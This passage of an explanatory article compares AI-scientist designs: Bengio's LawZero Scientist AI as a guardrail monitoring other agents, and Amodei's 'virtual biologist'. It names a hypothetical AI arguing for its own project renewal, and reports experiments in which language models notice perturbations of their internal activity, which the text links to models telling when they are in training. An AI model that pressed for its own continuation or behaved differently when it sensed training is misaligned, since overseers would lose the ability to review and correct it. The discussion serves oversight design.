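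Even a fast Scientist AI might not attract the largest companies. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. His team therefore also offers Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents, so that a company could keep an agent's speed and still check its riskier actions.

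### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* gives $30 million. One figure may be in Canadian dollars and the other in US dollars. Bengio told the Guardian that LawZero wants to demonstrate its method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a small demonstration would not be enough to guard the strongest agents.

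By late November 2026, LawZero had published designs and theory but had not announced a trained Scientist AI. Its *Research* page describes a newer version of the plan, in which a generator suggests ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. The page also reports experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy.

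That result matters for safety because a model that notices such changes might be able to tell when it is in training, but the result is not a test of Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components at scale. Until LawZero reports results from that work, nobody can compare Scientist AI with an agent on a real research problem.

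### Amodei's virtual biologist

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a more independent kind of AI scientist in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He thinks AI in biology should be pictured as a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing methods and running experiments, rather than as a tool for analysing data. It could control robots or tell people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He suggests that millions of copies could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

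His best argument for an integrated scientist is about discoveries that people could have made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which turned out to be part of bacteria's immune system, but took about 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. A system that understood both bacterial immunity and gene editing might have seen the connection sooner. Drexler's services might miss it if nobody thought to ask for a comparison.

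Seeing such connections requires broad knowledge and the freedom to follow an unexpected idea, but not an unbounded goal. Amodei describes an AI that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. His hopes of preventing Alzheimer's and nearly eliminating deaths from cancer are goals for society, and he doesn't propose giving them to one system to pursue without limit. A laboratory could instead use his virtual biologist for a two-year project on the causes of Alzheimer's.

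The end date would be harder to enforce if the virtual biologist also argued for its own renewal, because somebody outside the project would need to understand the work well enough to refuse. Amodei expects such systems to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Slow experiments would hold them back, but at ten times human speed an AI system could still do up to ten years' worth of reading, analysis and planning between annual reviews. A yearly review designed for human scientists could therefore come far too late, so a funder would need to schedule reviews by how much work the AI had done.
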